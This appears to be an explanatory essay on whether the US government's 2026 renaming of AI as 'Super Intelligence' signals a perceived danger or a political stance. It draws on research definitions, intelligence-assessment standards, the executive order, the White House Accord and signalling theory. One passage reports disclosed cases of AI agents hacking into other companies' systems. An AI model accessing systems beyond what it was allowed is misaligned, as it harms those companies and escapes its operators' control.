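# Does a government that calls advanced AI "superintelligence" report a danger or take up a political position?

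## What does "superintelligence" mean, and what is a threat assessment?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "superintelligence" to mean a machine intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine. On 29 September 2026, however, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch of the United States government to call all AI, including ordinary chatbots, "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Companies use the word to advertise, and campaigners use it to warn of machines that people could not control. When a government uses it, listeners may therefore take it as a warning, a boast or a move in a negotiation, and each would show something different about what that government believes.

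The research idea is written as superintelligence, one lower-case word, and the American official name as Super Intelligence, two capitalised words. The official name was introduced without a definition, and Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one.

### The research term and its neighbours

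The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). In a passage reproduced by the e-book service Bookmate, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

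The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted creativity in science, wisdom and social ability among those fields. This definition excludes a chess program, which excels at only one thing, and a machine slightly better than a good scientist, which is not much smarter than the best. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they are worse than a person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

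Bostrom deliberately left other matters open. The machine could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. The definition also doesn't cover what the machine would want or whether it would hurt anyone. Those who think superintelligence is dangerous need a further argument linking great ability to harm, and Bostrom gave one at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* quotes the definition associated with that book, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains". This wording drops the comparison with the best brains but still requires breadth.

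Superintelligence is easily confused with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and frontier AI. AGI usually means a hypothetical system that matches human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* explains it this way and describes superintelligence as the step beyond. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some model is always at the frontier, however good or bad it is by human standards, so a government can use the term without taking a view on how machines compare with people. Using "AGI" or "superintelligence" in the research sense does involve taking such a view.

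According to most 2026 coverage, current systems do not meet the research definition of superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the latest frontier models as "nowhere near" the level that experts describe, although they are good at particular tasks. Experts disagree about how wide the gap is, and they have no agreed test even for AGI, the lower threshold.

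Companies were using the word loosely well before the government adopted it. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler remarked that the vocabulary now seems to change as fast as the technology. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who said that developers have every interest in calling their products super and that the label is "just marketing". People who worry about AI noticed the change too. In *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that others had co-opted the word to hype "spikily human-level AI", meaning systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. The participant thought the choice was to fight for the old meaning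 or retreat to a more specific term.

Campaigners have kept closer to Bostrom's meaning. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders has since co-sponsored a bill to ban it. Both want to stop superintelligence from being built, so they must mean something that does not yet exist.

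### What a threat assessment contains

In a threat assessment, analysts use evidence to judge what could cause harm, how, and how likely it is, and they state how confident they are in that judgement. Intelligence agencies write these assessments so that officials can decide what to do.

A well-known public example is *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017), which presents the conclusions of the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The agencies first explained that "we" meant all three of them, and that they had not assessed whether Russia changed the result because American politics and public opinion lie outside their job. The public version gave the same conclusions as a secret version, but without the full supporting intelligence. The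 National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) follows the same pattern, so readers of such documents normally see the judgements and only part of the evidence.

The document states both the harm and who was responsible. In the passage that IBTimes UK quoted, the agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign to undermine public faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton's candidacy. They also all judged that Putin's government had aspired to help Trump's chances by discrediting Clinton, and the document records that the CIA and the FBI held this judgement with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted in its review that this was the only judgement in the document on which the agencies' confidence differed.

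Likelihood and confidence are separate quantities, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, explained in a note on how to read the assessment (ODNI, 2017). Likelihood is how probable it is that something has happened or will happen. Confidence is how well the evidence, reasoning and precedents support that judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that heads has an even chance. An analyst with one unreliable informant might call a coup likely but have low confidence in that judgement.

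Agencies must also use likelihood words in a fixed sense. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs American intelligence analysis, ties each expression to a range of probabilities:

| Expression | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
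| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, consider rival explanations, report significant differences between agencies and explain any change from earlier judgements. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. ODNI also tells analysts not to bend an assessment to suit any audience, political agenda or preferred policy. This rule forbids positioning, which means choosing words, such as "superintelligence", for their effect on an audience whatever the speaker believes.

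These rules are a response to intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand, in 2004, that the agencies express their uncertainty properly. The first version of the directive, in 2007, required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies applied them inconsistently. The format makes a judgement specific enough for an outsider to check, but it does not guarantee that the judgement is true.

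A speech doesn't have to meet these standards. A politician can announce a danger without citing a source, giving a probability or mentioning that an official disagreed, and the audience usually won't notice what is missing. Careful officials distinguish their agencies' assessments from their own views. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) records that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee in March 2026 that her briefing on the agencies' annual assessment did not represent her personal views. Even insiders get confused when officials blur this distinction. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) describes how, before the 2017 assessment, intelligence officials' conflicting public and private statements made it unclear what the agencies thought, until President Obama ordered a full review. Leaks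 to the press then created another risk, since analysts could be swayed towards a conclusion already in the newspapers.

### Powerful and dangerous are different claims

The annual assessment that Gabbard presented is less specific about AI than about other subjects. Elsewhere, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) used standard terms for likelihood, such as when it wrote that al-Qa'ida "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members and that hardship in Cuba and Haiti will "almost certainly" continue through the year. On AI, the agencies called it a defining technology of the century, named China as the most capable competitor and wrote that humans must keep control of the machines. They mentioned a "risk of AI autonomy" but gave no likelihood, confidence level or description of how the harm would occur. They may have more to say about it in private, since they offered policymakers further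 information in a classified setting. But readers can't tell from the public passage whether the agencies thought a loss of control was remote or probable.

Much of that passage consists of capability claims, statements that a technology is powerful. A threat claim is a statement that a technology could cause a named harm. The following two sentences, both invented, show the difference:

- Capability claim: "The newest AI models find flaws in software faster than most human experts."
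- Threat claim: "Within a year, criminals will probably use AI models to shut down a large hospital's computers."

A claim about AI's capability can support a claim that it is a threat, but only in combination with other facts. For software flaws to lead to a power cut at a hospital, someone must want to attack it and have access to a capable model, and the hospital must have weak defences. A threat also doesn't require outstanding ability, since a mediocre model in charge of a power station could cause a blackout by mistake. Calling AI "super" tells a reader, at most, how powerful the speaker thinks it is. In the renaming order, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Trump justified the new name by citing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", which is an admiring claim about capability.

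The word has carried both praise and alarm from the start. Good's paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." But he said the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom also wrote enthusiastically in Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, describing superintelligence as the last invention that biological humans would need to make and a quick route to all sorts of new technologies.

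Military writers have shown how easily admiration for advanced AI can turn into fear. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes AGI as the "ultimate asymmetric weapon", beyond even nuclear precedents, and calls on commanders to treat the competition for it as an existential contest. The machine's supposed ability is the same as in the optimistic accounts, but the article differs from them on who holds the machine and what they mean to do with it, neither of which is part of the meaning of "superintelligence".

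### Three readings of the official word

A government that calls advanced AI "superintelligence" may be reporting a danger. On this reading, officials have weighed evidence, concluded that advanced AI could do grave harm, and chosen a word strong enough to convey that. The word should then rest on threat claims that include a harm, a likelihood and a degree of confidence, even if the public sees only part of them.

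Leaders may instead use the word to position themselves in domestic politics. They would then choose it for its effect on voters and firms, for instance to make a distrusted technology sound impressive or to please the companies that build it. They could do this whatever they privately thought of the danger.

The government may also be signalling to foreign governments. A signal is a word or act meant to change what others believe about the sender. Washington might want rivals to think it is further ahead than they had supposed, or want allies to accept its terms for the debate. Tom's Guide reported that when Trump announced the name to the United Nations General Assembly, he said he hoped the world's documents would adopt it too.

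These readings can all be true at once. A president may fear a technology, think that a grand name for it will win votes, and be glad if Beijing notices. Proof that the word pleases industry is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the government is afraid. Researchers can test how much each motive explains the choice of word, and whether officials would have made the same choice if they had seen no danger.

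Sincerity is also separate from accuracy. Good appears to have believed his own forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist before the end of the twentieth century. Superintelligence Record's *I. J. Good* lists that forecast among the failures. A government could be sincerely alarmed and just as mistaken, while an official who adopted the word only to flatter an audience could be right about the danger.

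## What did the United States government change in 2026?

The renaming took ten days, from a social media vote to an executive order. On 19 September 2026 President Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to pick a better name for artificial intelligence, a term he called inaccurate and "ineloquent". The Tribune's *Trump seeks public vote on alternatives to AI names* lists the choices he offered: Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was not among them, although two of the three would also have shortened to "SI". Trump ran several such polls, and "superior intelligence" won at least one, according to Walker's *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (2026). None of the three names is an established term in AI research. Trump seems to have wanted a grander adjective and probably did not have Bostrom's concept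 in mind. Walker asked the White House about this and got no immediate answer.

On Monday 21 September Trump posted again, this time about people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He insisted that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), whose headline puts "super intelligence" in quotation marks. He also wrote that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet*, interpreted the post more favorably, as support for innovation with accountability.

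### The General Assembly speech

Trump announced the new name to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, the day before the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was due in Washington. He said that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", and that "super" was a "much more accurate term". His other reason was that "it sounds much better", a remark quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He did not define "superintelligence".

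The speech mentioned specific harms, including AI that kills everyone and robots that attack people, but Trump brought them up to ridicule those who predict them. He said that the same people had once forecast mass death from global warming. He briefly urged caution himself, calling the technology amazing and adding that "we have to be careful", and said that the government would monitor it and could use its existing law enforcement powers. Walker quotes him promising to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in", and rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control it. Trump was using a research term while dismissing the warnings that a listener who knew the term might have expected to accompany it.

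### The order, clause by clause

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it cannot change a law that Congress has passed. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints all four sections of the order in full.

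Trump explains the change in section 1. He writes that American scientists named the field seventy years ago and that today's technology far exceeds what they had in mind. He says the newest systems not only imitate or automate parts of human intelligence but also amplify human ingenuity and allow new forms of creativity in science, medicine and nearly everything else. He concludes that the government's vocabulary should reflect "the limitless opportunities they create for the American people".

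All of this consists of claims about capability and promises of benefit. The order never uses the words "risk", "danger", "threat" or "safety", and it names no rival country. The only problem that Trump describes in section 1 is an outdated name. The White House gave the same explanation in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, saying that the name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". Trump had said that morning, "It's very powerful." An order about terminology doesn't need to discuss hazards, so their absence doesn't prove that officials saw none, but the text provides no evidence that the word reports a danger.

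Section 1 ends with the policy that the executive branch will use the new terms and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old ones "in any applicable setting". Trump does not explain what refusing to acknowledge a word would involve. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns clients about the phrase and advises companies to word their proposals, filings and replies to agencies carefully.

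Section 2 requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other papers that are not statutes, as far as the law allows. They need not rewrite existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. Some new documents will still contain both the old and new terms. An official who writes a report about the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, for instance, must write "Super Intelligence" in her own sentences but use the act's legal title.

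That act matters for section 3(a), where Trump supplied the definition that his speech had lacked. He took it from existing law. "Super Intelligence" means the technologies that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a provision of the act, already calls "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), sets out what that provision requires:

- The system must be machine-based.
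- It must work towards objectives that humans have defined.
- It must be able to "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

These conditions don't include any level of ability. A spam filter meets them because it predicts which messages are junk. So do programs that recommend films or play chess, though Bostrom's definition excludes chess programs. The official name therefore covers a great deal that researchers would never call superintelligence. It also might not clearly cover what worries some campaigners most, a machine that pursues goals no human gave it, because a lawyer could argue that such a machine does not work towards "human-defined objectives".

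This also makes the order inconsistent. In section 1, Trump justifies the new name by pointing to "today's frontier systems", but in section 3(a) he applies it to every system the old name covered, however simple.

In section 3(b) he gave the job of drafting a new legal definition to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Section 4 is mostly the standard legal text found at the end of executive orders. Under it, nobody can use the order as grounds for suing the government. Arnold & Porter's lawyers found no duties on private parties and no penalties in the order, and concluded that for most companies it "changes very little in the immediate future".

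### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a one-page agreement with six technology executives, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House meeting but did not sign.

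The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
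- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

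The Accord comes closer to a threat claim than anything in the order. It names kinds of harm, one of which had already occurred: Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, hacked into other companies' systems. The Accord still falls far short of a threat assessment, since the signatories gave no likelihoods, no levels of confidence and no account of how a biological or chemical attack might happen. They used "frontier models" for the systems that call for special controls. "Super Intelligence" would not have singled out those systems, because under the order it also includes spam filters. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not mention the Accord. Trump signed the two documents on the same day, but he did not give the dangers named in the Accord as a reason for the order's new term.

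Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

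It could still have indirect legal effects. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think a company that publicly promises these controls and then neglects them could face claims for deceptive practices and, if it is listed, for misleading its investors. They also think courts and insurers might come to treat the four layers as ordinary good practice, even for companies that never signed. Whether any of this happens depends on what regulators and private litigants decide to do.

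### How agencies carried it out

Some officials acted before the order was issued. Shortly after the General Assembly speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the staff of the bureau that runs American missions to the United Nations and other international bodies. Under the subject line "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI", he told them to replace every reference to AI in their "documents and positions". The only reason he gave was "the president's remarks at the GA today". The Associated Press obtained the email, which Boston 25 News quotes in *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence'*.

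Kratsios used the new word at the Security Council the next day, in a speech against global regulation of AI. He spoke of nations that adopt superintelligence, companies that build it and laws against its harmful uses. The older term would have fitted equally well in each phrase. On 20 October the State Department extended the change to all its staff. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that an internal cable applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records.

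Other agencies followed at different times. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the term. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and the companies listed on it, held a roundtable using the new terms on 9 November. The Food and Drug Administration adopted them a week later and said that companies sending it information had no new obligations, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. By 27 November the Commerce Department was using them in a notice about an export programme. Carter (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, that Trump had also given the name to a new coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton,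 the director of national intelligence.

On the day of the order, Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot website where people can ask questions about government services in plain language. The White House described the site with the new term, Super Intelligence, in what was the term's most ordinary use, and the site meets the definition in section 3(a). MeriTalk reports that it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and should later handle passport renewals.

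### The posts about "the enemy" and the SEC

The order applies only to the executive branch, but Trump was soon demanding that other people use the word. On 8 October he wrote on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the "new and more accurate term" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty. On 27 October he complained about the Wall Street Journal's vocabulary and promised that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term in "all relevant documents, and everything else". RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes that post and a defence from the White House spokesperson Liz Huston, who said the government should use a name that reflects "the full promise and opportunities of this technology".

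On 28 November Trump criticized Shannon Bream, a Fox News presenter, for repeatedly saying "artificial" instead of "super" intelligence. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that he wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, "will soon be making that term mandatory", and that Atkins "likes ACCURACY in language". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* observed that Trump did not say who would have to use the term or how Atkins would enforce this. The SEC had announced no formal change by the next day.

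The SEC has some ways to press listed companies. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, the agency could define the term and treat similar words as misleading to investors. Its staff could also issue guidance and question companies that ignore it. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including an analysis of its benefits and its cost to companies. Companies might then sue, arguing that the government was violating their First Amendment right to free speech by forcing them to speak in a certain way. A rule on company filings wouldn't apply to Bream's programme. She kept saying "AI" that Sunday, and told a senator that "the questions are still the same" whatever people call the technology.

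These posts show that Trump cares a good deal about the word. He doesn't claim in them that AI is a threat, and he repeatedly gives accuracy as his reason for using the word. That is hard to reconcile with his own order, which requires the government to use "Super Intelligence" even for the simplest recommendation software.

### The definition due on 28 November

A new definition could remove that difficulty. In section 3(b), Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose wording that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1", say whether it should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence, list the other statutes that Congress would need to amend, and recommend any further steps for the president. The deadline was 28 November, the day of the post about Bream.

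There is no public sign that he delivered the proposal, and the White House does not appear to have published one. This is weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because the order requires him only to submit the text to the president and, as Arnold & Porter note, does not specify whether it will be made public.

The content of the proposal would matter more than its timing. If Kratsios limited Super Intelligence to systems with the abilities that Trump praises in section 1, the official name would be closer in meaning to the research term. Officials would then have to judge a system's capability to decide whether it qualifies, which the present definition does not require. Many laws rely on the existing definition, so a narrower one could exempt some products and a broader one could cover new ones. Wiley's lawyers expect the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the Security Council,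 in which he stressed growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international controls.

Only Congress can change the statutory definition. Trump could by himself change the definition in his order, but there is no sign that he has. So for now, American officials must use "Super Intelligence" for the same machines they called "artificial intelligence" before the order.

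## When can a government's words reveal what it believes?

Outsiders can't see what the officials behind Trump's order believe. They have to infer it from what the government says and does, and words are easy to fake. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly by looking at threats of war, where outsiders can't see whether a government would really fight. The same reasoning applies to whether a government thinks advanced AI is dangerous. Saying or doing something is evidence of a belief only if governments that hold the belief are more likely to say or do it than governments that don't.

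### Signals and indices

In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Signals are statements or actions that a government can easily produce whether or not they are true. Indices are harder to fake, because they require too much sacrifice or are too much a part of what the government is. According to the profile *Robert Jervis: Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he combined Thomas Schelling's work on the credibility of threats with ideas from the sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*.

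Suppose a minister calls an AI model a menace. His speech is a signal, since he could give it without believing a word. If his ministry has also quietly stopped using the model, and works more slowly as a result, that is an index. The ministry would have had little reason to accept the delay if its officials thought the model was safe.

An index can still mislead, because a government that learns which behaviour foreigners trust has a reason to stage it. Observers also disagree about what to trust. Yarhi-Milo, a scholar of international relations, argues that personal biases and organisations' interests and habits affect which indicators people find credible. She therefore expects a country's political leaders and its intelligence agencies to read the same adversary differently.

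### How much can cheap talk convey?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a message can be informative, within limits, even when the sender has a reason to exaggerate. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

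Their standard example applies easily to a government that warns the public. Suppose the true danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the government knows the number. The public wants its response to match the danger, so if it knew the danger was 0.40, it would take precautions of 0.40. The government wants the response to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, *b*, and the public knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants.

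Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the public believes any exact figure the government announces. When the danger is 0.40, officials want a response of 0.45, so they announce 0.45. The public comes to expect this and subtracts 0.05. Officials then add more to compensate, and the public subtracts more, so exact figures can't stay believable.

Broad categories can, because an official who wants to exaggerate has to jump a whole category. With *b* at 0.05, the public can tell at most three messages apart. The names below are invented:

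| Message | True danger | Public's response |
|---|---|---|
| "minor" | 0–0.13 | 0.07 |
| "serious" | 0.13–0.47 | 0.30 |
| "grave" | 0.47–1 | 0.73 |

The public's response to each message equals the average danger in the range that message covers. An official who knows that the danger is 0.40 would like a response of 0.45. Saying "serious" gets a response of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while saying "grave" gets 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. She therefore does better with "serious", the honest word, even though she would like to exaggerate a little.

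At each boundary, the government is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. When the danger is 0.47, for example, officials want a response of about 0.52, which is halfway between the responses the two messages would produce, 0.30 and 0.73. This indifference makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 here. A fourth message is impossible because, even if the lowest range had zero length, the other three would need lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

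The most alarming message is therefore the vaguest. Officials in this example are tempted only to overstate the danger. When they say "minor", the public can believe them and knows the danger fairly precisely, since nobody who wanted a strong response would say that unless the danger were very small. They are always tempted to say "grave", so that word has to cover more than half the scale.

The wider the gap between what the government and the public want, the less words can convey. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1:

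| Government's bias (*b*) | Most messages possible | Range of the most alarming one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74–1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47–1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30–1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10–1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 |

At 0.25, the second range would have to be longer than the first by the length of the entire scale, which leaves no room for the first. Every message then means the same thing, so the public learns nothing. Similar interests don't guarantee that words will be informative. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the full theorem, under which any smaller number of messages is also a stable outcome, including a single message that everyone ignores.

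The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. In the opposite case, where a government wants people to worry less than the facts warrant, its reassurances become vague and its warnings become precise and believable, because it would rather not give them. A reader therefore needs to know what a government wants from its audience before deciding how much to trust its warnings or reassurances.

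The model also assumes that the message has no later consequences, which is often untrue in diplomacy. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager points out that a threat over one dispute can damage relations between two countries on everything else. A government that doesn't care much about the dispute has a reason not to take that risk. Its rivals can therefore learn something about how much it cares from a threat, even though making the threat does the government no direct harm.

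### One message, two audiences

Crawford and Sobel's sender speaks to one receiver, but voters, companies and foreign governments all hear a president's public statements. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two situations is true and sends the same message to two audiences that want different things. For each situation, the model adds up what the sender gains or loses with each audience by telling the truth.

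An invented example shows how a second audience can make a sender more honest. A government knows whether a technology is dangerous or harmless. It would like foreign rivals to think it is dangerous, so that they make concessions, and it would like investors to think it is harmless. The figures show how much it gains by telling the truth instead of lying:

| True situation | With rivals | With investors | With both, in public |
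|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Harmless | −1 | +4 | +3 |

A government speaking only to rivals would warn of danger even if the technology were harmless, so they have no reason to believe its warnings. Investors have no reason to believe its private reassurances either, because it would give them even if the technology were dangerous. In public, a lie that helps the government with one audience does it more harm with the other, so both can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They suggest that the same may happen when a politician speaks to liberal and conservative voters together.

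A second audience can also ruin honest communication, an effect they call subversion. People who write letters of recommendation may be less frank if they know the candidate will read them. Leaders at a summit who had to negotiate in public might only posture for voters at home.

Later work supports the general idea but shows that it has limits. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, which has two possible situations, a sender who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to three situations and found cases in which private talk was informative but no public statement was credible.

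Speaking to several audiences disciplines a government only when a claim that impresses one audience would hurt the government with another. If voters, companies and foreign rivals would all be impressed by the word "superintelligence", whatever the truth about the technology, the government loses nothing by using it, and a larger audience does not make the word more believable.

### How costs make a message believable

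A government can make its words more believable by taking a step that wouldn't be worthwhile if it didn't mean them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover, for instance to mobilise troops. They tie their hands by exposing themselves to a later penalty if they don't keep their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. This punishment is called an audience cost.

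In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that this result depends on treating the two kinds separately. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also makes victory more likely if war comes, which changes what the leader later wants to do. When Slantchev included both effects in one model, leaders could bluff. A costly act is therefore better evidence than a free one, but it doesn't prove that the leader is sincere.

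An act that takes money or effort reveals a government's belief only if it would be harder for a government that doesn't hold that belief. Replacing a word on thousands of government web pages takes staff time, but it takes the same amount whether or not officials are afraid of AI, so it doesn't help an observer tell whether they are. An executive order can require almost no sacrifice. Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, counts symbolic executive orders among public acts that require no sacrifice and change nothing of substance, and suggests that politicians may use them to show a group of supporters that they share its preferences.

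### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

Audience costs, the penalties voters impose on leaders who make public threats and then back down, are central to the argument that democratic leaders can make their public words credible. Fearon set out the theory in 1994, but researchers had little direct evidence that voters punish leaders this way until Tomz (2007) ran survey experiments for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. People disapproved more of an imaginary president who threatened to use force in a foreign conflict and then backed down than of one who stayed out. This held under a wide range of conditions, and the disapproval was stronger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

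Tomz's experiments showed that audience costs exist, but not whether they are large enough to matter. Trager notes in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare them with the political cost of going to war. If a president would lose five points of approval by backing down and ten by fighting, he would still be better off backing down, and a foreign government that knew this would doubt his threat.

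*Is There a Trump Effect?* reports another experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. The researchers surveyed 1,991 Americans in January 2017, as they explained in Good Authority. Each person read about an international crisis involving Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. The leader either stayed out, made a threat and backed down, or made a threat, backed down and explained that he had new information. The equal costs suggest that partisanship didn't shield Trump when he backed down from a specific threat. But the researchers ran the survey before he had governed, and voters who have since heard years of his statements might react differently.

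The strongest objections come from history. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for signs that audience costs had affected what leaders did, and found hardly any. They looked for cases that should have suited the theory, in which a democratic leader had issued a clear ultimatum, preferably with a show of force. The clearest was the Suez crisis of 1956, which they classify as a case where the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish the leader for it.

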